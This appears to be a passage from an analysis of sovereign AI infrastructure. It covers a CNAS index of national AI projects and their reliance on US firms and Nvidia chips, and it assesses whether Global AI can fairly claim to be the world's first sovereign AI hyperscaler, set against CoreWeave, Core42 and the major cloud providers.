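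Researchers classify 59 percent of the projects as infrastructure, 32 percent as models and 9 percent as data. More than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve a US company, so about half of all the projects in the comparison do. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

Countries may be becoming somewhat more independent. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 percent in April 2026, when CNAS first published the index, to 37 percent in its August update. Such projects made up about half of those added since January. Some may have undisclosed foreign suppliers, so dependence could be higher than these figures suggest.

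The index counts projects, so a small research cluster counts the same as a national program costing billions. The funding totals are also a poor guide, because CNAS adds announced plans to money governments have already spent. A foreign partner can be anything from a supplier of network cables to the company running the site. The index is therefore good evidence that foreign involvement is common, but weaker evidence of how much control governments have given up.

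CNAS observes that governments building their own data centers to avoid depending on American clouds often fill them with American chips, which replaces one dependence with another. A foreign government that rents from Global AI is even more dependent, since the building, the operator and the chips are all American.

Based on what is publicly known, Global AI's business would not meet the index's definition. It has no known government funding, and its sales pitch to private companies has little to do with national strategy. HUMAIN's data centers in Saudi Arabia would probably qualify, but its planned campus with Global AI probably would not, because the definition requires investment in domestic computing and the campus would be in another country.

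### Is Global AI a hyperscaler?

Global AI has neither the very large scale nor the many sites that the word "hyperscaler" implies. CoreWeave had about 1.7 gigawatts in use by September, roughly 100 times the capacity of the one data center Global AI is known to run, and it still does not present itself as a hyperscaler. On its website, quoted by Meinhardt and colleagues, CoreWeave promises customers speed and scale that "hyperscalers simply can't match".

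The gap in borrowing power is even wider. J.P. Morgan's analysts think the hyperscalers could still borrow $1.7 trillion, almost 4,000 times Global AI's loan. According to *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI*, the 31 companies that the bank counts in AI and data center finance had over $576 billion of bonds outstanding, or about $19 billion each on average. That average is more than 40 times what Global AI borrowed.

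The label fits Global AI's ambitions better. A gigawatt across several sites by the end of 2029 would make it a large operator, though still smaller than CoreWeave was in 2026. But it would still operate differently from a hyperscaler. Hyperscalers keep costs down by having many customers share the same machines, so one customer can use capacity another leaves idle. Global AI's single-tenant machines sit idle whenever their customer doesn't need them. Issa dislikes the word "cloud," but "neocloud" describes the company better.

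In its December 2025 release about HUMAIN, Global AI accurately called itself "a U.S.-based sovereign AI infrastructure company". It added the hyperscaler claim in a later release about Nvidia's Vera Rubin machines, but it has not announced a second working data center since.

### Is it the world's first?

Core42, in the United Arab Emirates, is the clearest earlier example of a sovereign AI provider. G42 formed it in 2023, a year before Kelly and Issa founded Global AI. Core42 presents itself as the Gulf's sovereign alternative to the American hyperscalers and promises to keep government and business data under national jurisdiction. CNAS lists an operating sovereign AI cloud in Abu Dhabi that has more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs and uses Core42 and G42 infrastructure and Oracle's cloud.

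Core42 also has computers in the United States and Europe, and it borrowed on a similar scale before Global AI did. Data Centre Solutions' *Core42 raises $550 million to scale global AI infrastructure* reports that HSBC arranged $240 million for it in February 2026 and $310 million in May. Core42 is an Emirati company, but its machines in the United States are also subject to US law, so its operations abroad raise the same questions as Global AI's.

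Others had also used the word "hyperscaler". Middle East AI News wrote that the venture HUMAIN and AMD announced in May 2025 aimed to create "a global AI hyperscaler". STACKIT, a German company, calls for an independent Europe and presents itself as the hyperscaler that can achieve this.

The established hyperscalers have a better claim to the label than any of these companies because they had the scale before they added isolated services. Amazon runs isolated clouds for secret work and has built infrastructure for British intelligence agencies. Microsoft and Google were also selling disconnected systems before Global AI's loan.

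Global AI could defend "first" by defining its category narrowly, as companies that build, power and run air-gapped AI data centers for one customer each and sell nothing else. It may well be the first such company, but that definition doesn't involve hyperscale, and Global AI has only one small data center known to be running.
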